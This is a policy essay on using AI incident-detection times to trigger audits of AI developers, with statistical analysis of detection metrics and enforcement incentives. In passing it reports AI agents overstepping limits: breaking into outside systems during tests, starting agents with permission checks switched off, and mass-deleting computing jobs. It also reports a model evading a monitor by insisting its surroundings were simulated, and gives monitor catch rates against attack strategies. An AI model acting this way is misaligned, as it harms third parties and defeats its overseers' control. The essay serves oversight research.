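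With a similar power over AI developers, a regulator could have ordered an audit of OpenAI in July, once the breach was public, and included the signals from May and June in its scope. But AI development isn't one of NIS2's listed sectors, so legislators would have to extend the directive or copy the power into an AI law. The authority can also choose not to use the power. An official with few staff, facing a powerful company, might decide that a written explanation is enough.

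| Law | Outside audit or evaluation | When the reporting clock starts | What slow detection triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly, from 2028 | When the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Nothing, unless the developer's own framework sets a target |
| California SB 53 | None required | At discovery | Nothing, with the same exception |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | None required | When the developer learns of the incident | Nothing specific |
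| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | External evaluators test models, and the Commission can evaluate them | When the company learns that its model was involved | Nothing automatic |
| NIS2 | Authorities can audit after a significant incident or a breach of the directive | When the organisation becomes aware of the incident | Possibly an audit, if it shows poor incident handling |

### The White House Accord

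The US federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
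2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

On paper, this suits a missed detection target better than Illinois's audit does. The internal team is explicitly required to check detection, and the external auditor assesses whether controls work rather than whether the company followed its own document.

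The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for these controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting.

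But Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it a narrow task and still keep its promise. Mascellino describes no link between the auditor's work and an incident or a missed target. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's firm sells AI assurance and so has an interest in the answer.

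Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei stressed it was only "a start". The accord weakens the complaint that less willing companies escape voluntary audits, since Meta and xAI have now promised to hire auditors too. But it doesn't cover developers that never signed, such as Microsoft and the Chinese companies, and a signatory that backs out faces embarrassment but no fine.

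### Objections to a legal requirement

AI changes faster than legislation. A 24-hour detection limit written into a statute might look strict now but far too lax once agents can do much more damage in an hour. Auditors have a similar problem. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may entrench bad policies and late ones may leave society exposed.

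This is a strong argument against putting technical details in a statute, but a weaker one against requiring an audit. A law could require each developer to set and publish a detection target, and let a regulator approve the number each year. Illinois already takes this approach to auditing methods. Auditors there must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which can change without new legislation. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must also report yearly and recommend any updates to the law. But few generally accepted standards for auditing AI monitoring exist yet, so the first auditors will have to invent much of the method.

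An industry body could perhaps revise such standards faster. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. But that body's authority rests on federal securities law, so the comparison supports legislation at least as much as it supports self-regulation.

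Critics also worry that compliance will replace judgement. Staff may spend their time collecting proof that the safety framework is up to date instead of asking why agents are leaving each other messages. Illinois's audit is vulnerable to this because the auditor starts from the company's own document. An audit under a power like NIS2's starts from something that went wrong, so it is harder to satisfy with paperwork. The two could work together, with a routine check every year and an investigation whenever an incident or a badly missed target warrants one.

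The shortage of qualified staff is harder to solve by legislation. California and Illinois have both given the work to emergency management agencies, which must now judge reports about deceptive AI models. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, so the work need not take money from emergency management. Governments can also leave most of the auditing to private firms and supervise them. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have the government license "independent verification organizations" for developers to hire, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the same idea. But a sudden legal requirement could make the shortage worse, because many developers would need auditors at once. Illinois's delay until 2028 gives the auditing profession some time to grow.

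President Trump has resisted new AI safety rules and told reporters that companies should police themselves. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Levi and colleagues warn of an "emerging patchwork" of state requirements, which could subject the same monitoring team to several overlapping audits.

The patchwork is less of a problem so far than it sounds, since the three state laws share a template and only Illinois requires an audit. Illinois would also accept compliance with a federal law at least as strict as its own. Governor Pritzker responds to the federal objection by saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (quoted in Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Presidential opposition may well decide whether a federal law passes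 before 2029, but it isn't evidence that audits would fail. The accord that Trump signed even states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

In the meantime, states could pass a small amendment requiring developers to report when they recognised each critical safety incident. States already collect the date of the incident itself, so officials could order an audit whenever the gap between the two exceeded the developer's published target. But this would give developers a strong incentive to argue that an incident had begun later than it seemed.

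## Whether detection time can be measured well enough to trigger an audit

Any contract or statute that requires an audit after slow detection depends on a measure of detection time. Suppose a developer has five incidents in a quarter and detects them after 2, 4, 6, 10 and 300 hours. The mean time to detect (MTTD) is 64.4 hours, although four of the five incidents took 10 hours or less. The median is 6 hours. The developer would miss a 24-hour target on the mean but meet it on the median.

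The median describes a typical incident well, but it would still be 6 hours if the slowest incident, the one an auditor would most want to know about, had taken a year. The mean reflects that incident, but a mean of 64.4 hours could also come from five incidents that each took two or three days. The mean therefore can't distinguish a developer whose monitoring is consistently slow from one whose monitoring failed once, and the two need different audits.

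Engineers who keep large websites running have argued about such averages for years. Davidovič's simulations in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report on site reliability engineering, showed that mean time to recover from incidents is a poor basis for decisions or for spotting trends. *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, by de Vesine and Luck, warns that such averages produce "spurious insights and perverse incentives", especially when incidents are rare.

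GitLab's *Incident Metrics* describes an alternative already in use. The company, which hosts software code, takes its median recovery time over 30 days and aims to deal with more than 80% of its severe incidents within 30 minutes. A developer could set the same kind of target for detection, such as detecting more than 80% of incidents within 24 hours. The developer in the example above would just miss that target, at exactly 80%, so a single incident would still decide whether an audit was triggered.

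### Incidents that are still open or that nobody has found

Suppose the fifth incident is a test that an auditor planted 300 hours before the end of the quarter, and the monitoring still hasn't found it when the quarter ends. It has no detection time yet, so the developer might leave it out and average the other four. The MTTD would then be 5.5 hours, far lower than if the monitoring had found the test just before the quarter ended.

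Statisticians have a standard way to include unfinished cases. The simplest version assumes that detection times are exponential, which means that the chance of detection in the next hour stays the same however long an incident has already run. Call this hourly rate $\lambda$. An incident detected after $t$ hours contributes $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ to the likelihood of the data, and one still undetected after $t$ hours contributes $e^{-\lambda t}$. With $d$ detections and $T$ hours of undetected running time across all the incidents, the likelihood is

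$$L(\lambda) = \lambda^{d} e^{-\lambda T},$$

which is largest when $\lambda = d/T$. The estimated mean is therefore $T/d$, the total time divided by the number of detections. Here that is 322/4 = 80.5 hours. It is higher than 64.4 because the fifth detection time is now *at least* 300 hours.

The 80.5 is much less misleading than the 5.5, but the exponential assumption fits this example badly. If detection times were exponential, one incident in a set of five would account for this much of the total in only about one in 9,000 sets. Real detection times are probably a mixture, because automated monitors flag some incidents within hours and the rest go undetected until somebody happens to look.

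Any measure of detection time leaves out incidents that nobody has found. Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests, in July, found three break-ins, the earliest from April. Its later alignment assessment disclosed a fourth, from January. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR's review. The January break-in therefore took between 26 and 35 weeks to detect. An MTTD calculated at the end of July would have left out what may well have been Anthropic's slowest detection.

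Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly reassuring about break-ins of this kind, but a search for internet access wouldn't find an agent that had sabotaged an experiment inside the company.

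It also seems odd to treat these detection times as measurements of monitoring. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents". Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so if OpenAI had gone public a month later, Anthropic's detection times would presumably have been a month longer with the same monitoring.

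### Five incidents are too few

Even complete data wouldn't solve the problem of small numbers. Suppose again that detection times are exponential, and that the developer's true MTTD (its average over a very long run) is $\mu$. The chance that the average of five incidents exceeds a cut-off $c$ is

$$P(\bar{t} > c) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \frac{(5c/\mu)^{k}}{k!}\, e^{-5c/\mu}.$$

If the true MTTD is exactly on target and the cut-off is the target itself, the developer would miss the target in 44% of quarters by chance alone. The table compares three cut-offs.

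| An audit follows if the average of five incidents is above | Chance of auditing a developer whose true MTTD equals the target | Chance of auditing a developer whose true MTTD is double the target |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 44% | 89% |
| 1.5 times the target | 13% | 68% |
| Twice the target | 3% | 44% |

The strict rule catches nearly all the developers that take twice as long as they promised to detect problems, but it also sends auditors to many whose monitoring is as good as they said. The loose rule almost never triggers an audit of an adequate developer, but in any one quarter it misses more than half of the slow ones. As with the Basel rules for banks, moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The strict rule makes most sense where auditors are already inside the company and a false alarm does little harm.

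Even if an audit required two misses, a developer exactly on target would have a 59% chance of triggering one within four quarters, assuming five incidents a quarter. The loose rule does better over a year. It would flag a developer with double the target MTTD at least once about 90% of the time, and would wrongly flag an adequate one about 11% of the time. But reaching that 90% takes the full year, which is a long time to leave bad monitoring uncorrected.

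The strict rule is less unfair than it looks from the 44% figure, because developers can protect themselves. A developer whose true MTTD is half the target has only a 3% chance of missing the target in a given quarter. A regulator might be happy with a rule that pushes developers to leave this much room, provided everyone understands that the real target is then about half the published one.

Using the median doesn't help when there are few incidents. If a developer's true median detection time equals its target, the median of five incidents will be above the target half the time, whatever the distribution of detection times.

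More incidents reduce both kinds of mistake. Under the same assumptions, an analyst would need 23 incidents and a cut-off of about 1.37 times the target to keep both below 5%. Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, thinks the critics of such metrics haven't given good reason to abandon them, and uses simulations to estimate the sample size needed to detect a change reliably. This seems right for companies with hundreds of outages a year. A developer with five serious AI incidents a quarter would need more than a year to collect 23, and by then it would have replaced its models and probably its monitoring. It would need even more incidents if real detection times have more extreme values than the exponential model allows.

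### Who finds AI incidents

A trigger could depend on who found an incident instead of how long it took. Two studies have counted this, with very different results.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database between 2020 and 2026. Internal monitoring had found 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and others outside the companies had found the other 456.

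The database collects failures that became public, so it usually leaves out problems that a company catches early and quietly fixes. Monitoring could therefore miss far fewer than 95% of incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring finds 800 of 1,000 incidents and only 8 of those become public, while outsiders find the other 200 and 152 become public. The database would then contain 160 incidents, 5% of them found internally, although monitoring had caught 80% of the total. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also excluded malicious misuse, which many developers' monitors are designed to catch, and relied on software to categorize the reports.

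They also found that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents complied at least partly with the monitoring duty in the EU's AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the others, and suggest that internal monitoring may be the most valuable place to start. But they counted the way an incident was detected as one sign of compliance, so incidents caught by monitoring were bound to score well. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether monitoring improves anything else.

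In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed Microsoft's incident tickets from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The monitors for the AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). Chen and colleagues partly blame immaturity, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software.

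"People" here includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, so 38.3% isn't the share that outsiders found. Most of the incidents also differ from the harms that AI developers' safety monitoring is meant to catch. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied closely, about half involved slow or failing services and 35.7% were failed deployments. Only 3.8% involved faulty content filters, the category closest to those harms. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but they won't notice an agent copying another company's data. Chen and colleagues also left out incidents that were still active, so the open-case problem could affect their data too. Incidents that nobody noticed never got a ticket, so they are also missing.

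So a developer can't use either study to determine what share of incidents its monitoring should catch. Both studies show that this share depends heavily on where the researchers looked.

### Planted incidents

An auditor who plants a test incident knows exactly when it began, and knows it exists even if the developer never finds it. Planted incidents therefore address the problems of unknown onsets, open cases and undiscovered incidents, at least for the kinds of incident the auditor thinks to plant. They also address the problem of having too few incidents, because 23 tests a quarter is fewer than two a week.

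In a risk report from April 2026, Anthropic described a small test in which it put five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's ordinary traffic. The second stage of its monitoring, which discards about 95% of what the first stage flags, passed on four of the five for human attention. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 28% and 99%. The result also doesn't include detection times. To measure those, Anthropic would have to record when a reviewer recognised each planted case.

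The moment of recognition matters because an incident may be flagged without anyone recognising it. In two real incidents, Anthropic's model mass-deleted jobs on a computing cluster, apparently by accident. The first stage of monitoring flagged both, but the second stage didn't pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to concentrate on more dangerous behaviour. A developer that measured detection time to the first flag would count both as detected.

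Test results also depend heavily on how hard the tests are. These are some of the results Anthropic reported for one of its first-stage monitors.

| Test material | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| A benchmark of harder cases | 87% |
| The same benchmark, with long stretches of harmless text before and after each case | 32% |
| Medium-effort attack strategies from METR | 7.5 of 10 |
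| METR's best attack strategy | About 0% |

Anthropic says that the 32% comes from conditions less like its real setup, in which the monitor checks a long transcript many times. Still, a developer could honestly report almost any catch rate by choosing which row to report. If planted tests are to trigger an audit, someone outside the monitoring team should therefore set their difficulty and keep it the same every quarter so that the results are comparable.

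Some real failures are hard to imitate in a synthetic attack. Anthropic later checked whether its new offline monitors would have caught the real break-ins by its models. They would have missed the one by Claude Mythos 5, because the model kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. Staff who write synthetic attacks will tend to give the agent an obviously bad plan. An agent that has convinced itself that no harm is possible is a harder test, and few people would have thought of it before it happened.

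Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to examine whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff escalate the flags. A planted incident can test all of this, but only if the auditor plants it where real incidents could happen. If the auditor only adds a transcript to the logs, the test can't detect agents that leave no logs.

### What developers would have to publish

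Jørgensen and Homewood recommend several reporting measures in the GovAI summary. Coverage, the share of activity that a company monitors, may be the most useful of these for an audit trigger because it applies even in a quarter with no known incidents.

Anthropic has published how much of its internal traffic it samples, which is part of the information needed to judge how well it can measure detection time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, one monitor checked 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. The cyber incidents that contributed to Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

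The effect of such a low rate is easy to calculate. If a monitor samples each exchange independently with probability $s$, the chance that it sees at least one of an incident's $m$ exchanges is

$$P = 1 - (1-s)^{m}.$$

At 0.2% coverage, an incident with 100 exchanges has an 18% chance of being seen, and one with about 350 has an even chance. At 25%, an incident with ten exchanges has a 94% chance. An average over both categories would be nearly meaningless, so Jørgensen and Homewood sensibly ask for coverage figures by type of deployment. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that offline monitoring now covered most other forms of internal agent use, which should make the earlier gap much smaller.

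A company can also have short detection times without any monitoring. In a case that ai.rud.is describes, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and Anthropic neither logged nor monitored that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. If they noticed quickly, the incident would improve the company's MTTD even though its monitoring detected nothing.

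However, Jørgensen and Homewood designed the reporting measures to help outsiders judge how well monitoring works, and they don't propose thresholds for triggering an audit. A developer would have to set one in advance, for example by committing to call the auditor if coverage falls below 90% for any type of agent with access to sensitive systems. The company can measure coverage precisely from its own logs, unlike average detection time, so there would be no argument over whether a missed target was due to luck.

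### Severity, very late detections and discovery by outsiders

A single target for all incidents lets minor ones mask slower detection of severe ones. Suppose a developer takes 100 hours to detect each of 16 minor incidents and 6 hours to detect each of 4 severe ones, for a mean of 81.2 hours. If each severe incident starts taking 60 hours to detect, the mean rises only to 92. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Microsoft's data on how long incidents take to resolve, where low-severity incidents stayed open longest because nobody was in a hurry to deal with them.

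Setting a separate target for each severity level fixes this, but it also splits an already small sample. The developer in the example would have only four severe incidents to average. For the most severe class, it is probably better to limit the detection time of each incident instead of the average.

To track recovery, GitLab counts the incidents that last more than 60 minutes, and the count helps determine whether a retrospective is mandatory. A similar rule for detection might set a target of 24 hours and trigger an audit if one incident takes more than seven days to detect. If detection times are exponentially distributed and average exactly 24 hours, the chance that a given incident exceeds the limit is $e^{-7}$, or about 0.09%. Over 20 incidents, the chance of a false alarm would be less than 2%.

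This rule isn't good at detecting mediocre monitoring. A developer with double the target MTTD would have only a 46% chance of exceeding the limit at least once in 20 incidents. But the rule suits rare, extreme failures, which seem to be the main problem so far, and it needs only a rough estimate of when an incident began. Anthropic's January incident would exceed a seven-day limit whether it took 26 weeks or 35 to detect.

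Recording whether outsiders discovered an incident is even simpler, because nobody has to measure a duration. GitLab also has a usable definition for this. It counts an incident as internally detected only if an automatic alert fired by the time somebody opened the incident record. An incident that staff declare by hand and only later link to an alert doesn't count. GitLab aims to detect more than 80% of severe incidents internally. An AI developer would need a further category for incidents that its employees noticed without an alert, because these are failures of the software but not necessarily of the company.

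A trigger that relies on outsiders noticing an incident depends on how alert they are. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Outsiders also cannot notice damage that stays inside the developer. The trigger therefore works best together with a limit for very late detections and regular planted tests, which can reveal slow monitoring when nobody outside has been hurt.

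### Harms that have no clear beginning

All of these measurements except discovery by outsiders require an estimate of when the incident began. Sidhu and colleagues list when a single incident begins and ends among the field's open problems. They note that the European Commission's reporting template has fields for start, end and detection dates but doesn't formally define them. Their guideline M4.3 calls for developers to record when signs of harm appeared and got worse, and to document any imprecision.

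Measured detection times depend on how a developer handles incidents with no recorded start. GitLab's recovery figures use the time when customers were first affected or, if nobody recorded that, the time when staff declared the incident. This lets GitLab calculate a figure for nearly every severe incident. The same convention would badly distort detection times, because an incident with no known start would appear to have been detected almost immediately.

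A range of possible start dates is better than a single invented date. If investigators can show that a harm began no later than March and the developer recognised it in June, detection took at least two months. A limit for very late detections can use that minimum, so investigators don't need to establish exactly when the harm started.

Some harms take time to detect even with perfect monitoring. Suppose a model that screens benefit claims wrongly flags 10% of legitimate claims from one group and 5% from another. No single decision reveals the difference. A standard test would need about 435 legitimate claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the model handles 50 such claims a week from each group, collecting enough takes nearly nine weeks, so a 24-hour target measured from the first wrongful flag would be unrealistic.

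A fairer starting point is the date when a competent check would have had enough data to reveal the pattern. Investigators could work out this date afterwards from the number of decisions and the size of the difference. The developer could also commit to running the check on a schedule, such as every 500 claims, and skipping a check or ignoring its result would trigger the audit. This would set a target for effort instead of detection time, which is less satisfying but much easier to verify.

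For other slow harms, it may be possible to time the failure of a safeguard instead. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons weren't running on traffic from Anthropic's contractors. As ai.rud.is explains, the setting that disabled them also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later checked the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, so there may have been no harm to date. But the date when the safeguard stopped working, or should have started, is known, and nobody noticed the failure for eleven months. Anthropic would have missed a detection target for failed safeguards by a wide margin, but a target for harmful incidents would not have covered this case.

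## Whether the threat of an audit makes developers look less hard

A developer keeps most of the records that determine whether it has missed a detection target. If a late detection triggers an audit, the developer has a reason to avoid recording a miss. It could set a target so loose that it never misses. It could date an incident's onset from the first complaint instead of the first break-in, or class the incident as minor so that the target doesn't apply. It could also leave its old logs unsearched. This is the hardest to catch because nobody has to write anything false.

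Under the illustrative seven-day limit, Anthropic's search of its test runs in July would have triggered an audit, while a developer that never searched would have avoided one. Anthropic searched when no such rule was in place, so nobody knows whether it would have searched as thoroughly under the rule.

### When honest recording pays

Suppose an audit costs the developer an amount $A$, counting staff time, delayed releases and bad publicity as well as any bill. If the developer records a miss, it pays $A$. If it hides the miss, somebody finds out with probability $q$, and the developer then pays for the audit plus a penalty $P$. Recording is cheaper when $A < q(A+P)$, which rearranges to

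$$P > \frac{A(1-q)}{q}.$$

If an audit costs $10 million, the penalty must exceed $90 million to make honest recording the cheaper choice when the chance of discovery is 10%, but only $15 million when the chance is 40%. Illinois can fine a developer at most $3 million for a repeat violation, so honest recording is cheaper there only if the chance of discovery is above 77%.

The required penalty also rises in proportion to the cost of the audit. METR and Redwood's computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation cost roughly $400,000, so most of a $10 million audit cost would have to come from delays and embarrassment. If the contract limited the audit to one team's monitoring and let other work continue, the cost might be $1 million, and the required penalty would fall from $90 million to $9 million.

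A 40% chance of discovery is achievable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that victims expose 10% of hidden misses, whistleblowers 15% and random audits 20%, each independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them exposes a given miss is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8, or about 39%.

Employees are already an important source of information about workplace safety. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) reports that employee complaints prompted about a quarter of the 35,820 inspections that the US regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), carried out in the 2015 fiscal year. Victims are a less complete source for AI incidents, since some never notice the intrusion. Tamper-evident logs make audits more productive because staff can't alter the record of a slow detection without leaving a trace, though the logs don't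 expose problems by themselves.

The condition above is an old result in the economics of law enforcement. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) model people who have caused harm and who confess if the sanction for confessing is no larger than the sanction for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. They prove that a regulator that relies on random checks can always get the same behaviour more cheaply by adding a suitable discount for confession, because it no longer has to examine anyone who confesses.

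In the model, people who confess pay a fixed amount and the authority leaves them alone, but under an audit trigger like M1.3, auditors examine the developer that reports a miss, so much of the saving disappears. This gives developers more reason to stay silent, but it doesn't make the trigger a mistake, since an audit is supposed to explain the failure as well as deter the next one.

Kaplow and Shavell also consider why people fail to report in practice. The discount for reporting may be too small, or people may underestimate the penalty or correctly judge that they won't be caught. Some don't realise they have done anything wrong, like a developer that hasn't detected its own incidents.

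### Why not knowing can be cheaper

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies firms that must investigate to find out whether they are breaking the rules. Its first example is the Coors Brewing Company, which reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the emissions, which state officials would never have learned of otherwise, and the officials then used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

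A search leaves documents behind, which makes the regulator more likely to find any harm the firm doesn't fix. Suppose the regulator would discover a $100 million harm half the time if the firm had searched and a quarter of the time if it hadn't. With a fine of $200 million, a firm that has searched expects to pay $100 million, which equals the harm, but a firm that hasn't searched expects to pay only $50 million. If the repair costs $60 million, society would gain $40 million from it, but the firm is better off not searching.

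Pfaff and Sanchirico would impose larger fines on firms that didn't investigate. In this example, doubling the fine for those firms to $400 million raises the expected fine to $100 million, which makes searching and repairing cheaper as long as the search costs less than $40 million.

Regulators can rarely see how hard a firm has searched, so the article suggests judging this from things they can see, such as how the violation came to light. In its example, firms that searched have a 30% chance of being caught, and 70% of those cases involve a revealing document. For firms that didn't search, the figures are 15% and 20%. The expected fine equals the harm for both groups if the regulator charges one and a third times the harm when it found such a document and eight times the harm when it didn't. (The article prints "one-third", but the calculation works only with one and a third.) For AI developers,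 this would mean a smaller fine for a late detection that auditors find in the company's own search results than for one that a victim reports.

Another suggestion, called "inverse negligence", is to add a penalty for harms caused by problems the firm would have fixed if it had known about them. When a repair is as easy as the one-day fix Anthropic made after METR's test, only not knowing about the problem would keep a developer from making it, so the extra penalty gives the developer a reason to look. The regulator would need a fair idea of what repairs cost, which is hard to get in a field this new.

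### What firms did with their own records

The closest precedent for a detection trigger comes from American factories. In late 1981, OSHA inspectors began checking plants' injury records on site to decide which plants to inspect. Some states and industries didn't use this procedure, so *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries* (Ruser and Smith, 1988) could compare changes in reported injuries across 3,059 uninspected plants. Reported injury rates fell by 5% to 14% where the procedure could apply.

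Some of that fall may have been real, since a plant could avoid an inspection by becoming safer. But if all of it was underreporting, it gives a rough idea of how much developers might underreport. A developer that understated its figures by 14% could report a mean of 24 hours when the true mean was nearly 28. AI developers could probably understate theirs by more than the plants did, because an injured worker knows about the injury, while perhaps only the monitoring team knows when it first saw an alert.

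A later OSHA scheme seems to have had less of this problem. From 1999, the agency targeted workplaces whose self-reported injury rates exceeded a cut-off. Li and Singleton found no cluster of workplaces reporting rates just below it. They point out that OSHA chose the cut-off after the reports were in, and that its inspectors audited past records. For workplaces near the cut-off, an inspection appears to have reduced injuries that led to time off, restricted duties or a job transfer by about 20% in the following year, but not in later years.

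Nobody knew where the line would be, so the smooth figures don't rule out underreporting by everyone. Hiding the line does remove the temptation to land just under it, but a trigger fixed in advance restores that temptation. Letting the chance of an audit rise gradually would partly solve this. With a sharp line at 24 hours, a developer that averages 24.5 hours can avoid a $10 million audit by reporting one hour less. If each extra hour adds five percentage points to the chance of an audit, the same lie saves only $500,000 on average.

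OSHA's checks on the records themselves have been thin. Reliable Plant's *Enhancing OSHA audit process could improve data accuracy* reports that the agency audited about 250 of roughly 130,000 high-hazard worksites a year and didn't always interview workers, the only source independent of the employer. If these audits were the only way to discover a false record, the penalty would have to be about 519 times the cost of being honest to deter false records. The congressional watchdog GAO found that OSHA had identified nearly 220,000 employers in 2019 that may not have sent in their figures, but had cited only 255 for failing to report over almost two years. An AI regulator would have only a few large developers to check, so it could easily do better.

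Audits can also make a company's figures look worse. Injury logs tend to become more complete after an inspection, according to ISHN's *Study*, a trade magazine's account of research on inspections in California. The researchers therefore used workers' compensation claims, and studied workplaces that the state had chosen at random. Injuries fell by 9.4% and, according to a review by the U.S. Department of Labor (2014), injury costs fell by 26%. Similarly, a developer's average detection time could rise after its first audit because staff start recording old incidents that they used to ignore. A rule that treated this rise as a new missed target would penalize the developer for keeping better records.

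### Discounts for disclosure

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower fines to firms that disclose their own violations. As Pfaff and Sanchirico describe the original version of its Audit Policy, the EPA waived the part of a fine that reflects a violation's gravity if the firm had discovered the violation through a systematic audit programme, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. Firms without a systematic programme got 75% off that part of the fine. The policy excluded repeated violations and any that had caused, or might cause, serious harm.

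Firms used the policy mainly to disclose minor violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined the cases filed under it, and more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping, according to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*. Four years earlier, Pfaff and Sanchirico had warned that firms might confess to minor harms in the hope that the regulator would stop looking for worse ones. The result fits that warning, but it may also reflect the policy itself, which gave firms with serious violations little reason to come forward.

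*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) is more encouraging. Firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so they seem to have deserved the lighter enforcement they received. In an earlier version of the study, however, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of this only at facilities with clean records, and facilities with worse histories showed no such improvement. A developer that has already hidden a missed target is therefore a poor candidate for leniency.

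In the model above, a discount for self-reporting greatly reduces the penalty needed to deter hiding. If a self-reported miss costs the developer $2 million instead of $10 million, and the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty has to exceed only $10 million, compared with $90 million before. The discount could come from a narrower audit that starts from the developer's own investigation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies similar reasoning when it is more lenient about faults that operators find themselves.

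AI developers shouldn't copy the EPA's exclusion of serious harm, because break-ins at other companies are the incidents outsiders most need to hear about. Skipping the audit would be worse, though, because nobody outside the company would learn why detection was slow. For a serious incident, keeping the audit and waiving the penalty makes more sense. The EPA's bar on repeated violations is worth copying, because without it a developer could miss its target every quarter and get the discount each time.

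Leniency also can't replace inspections. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an evaluation of the EPA's policy, concludes that self-policing reduces inspection costs but doesn't eliminate them, because firms must still believe that the regulator might inspect them.

### Random audits and suspicion

A developer that knows when auditors will come can report honestly only on those days. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this. A firm reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, and the auditor compares some reports with the truth. One firm always exaggerates by five percentage points, and another exaggerates only when it doesn't expect an audit. The table shows the average number of rounds before the auditor caught each firm, over 30 runs.

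| Audit schedule | Firm that always exaggerates | Firm that is honest when it expects an audit |
|---|---|---|
| One audit on a known date | 5.0 | Never caught |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never caught |
| Four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never caught |
| Four random rounds, kept secret | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Two known dates, then every round after a suspicious result | 4.0 | Never caught |

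Keeping audit dates secret matters much more here than making them random. Random dates are useless against a firm that knows them and cheats carefully. The gap between 1.3 and 2.0 rounds mostly reflects how early the first audit happened to fall. With secret dates, the auditor caught the firm in all 30 runs, even when the firm tried to guess the dates.

The suspicion-driven schedule was slower to catch the firm that always exaggerates, but it left only four exaggerated reports unaudited, compared with eight under the four-audit schedules. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it used twice as many audits. Against the careful firm, both of its planned audits found honest reports, so they raised no suspicion. An audit rule triggered only by a recorded miss has the same weakness.

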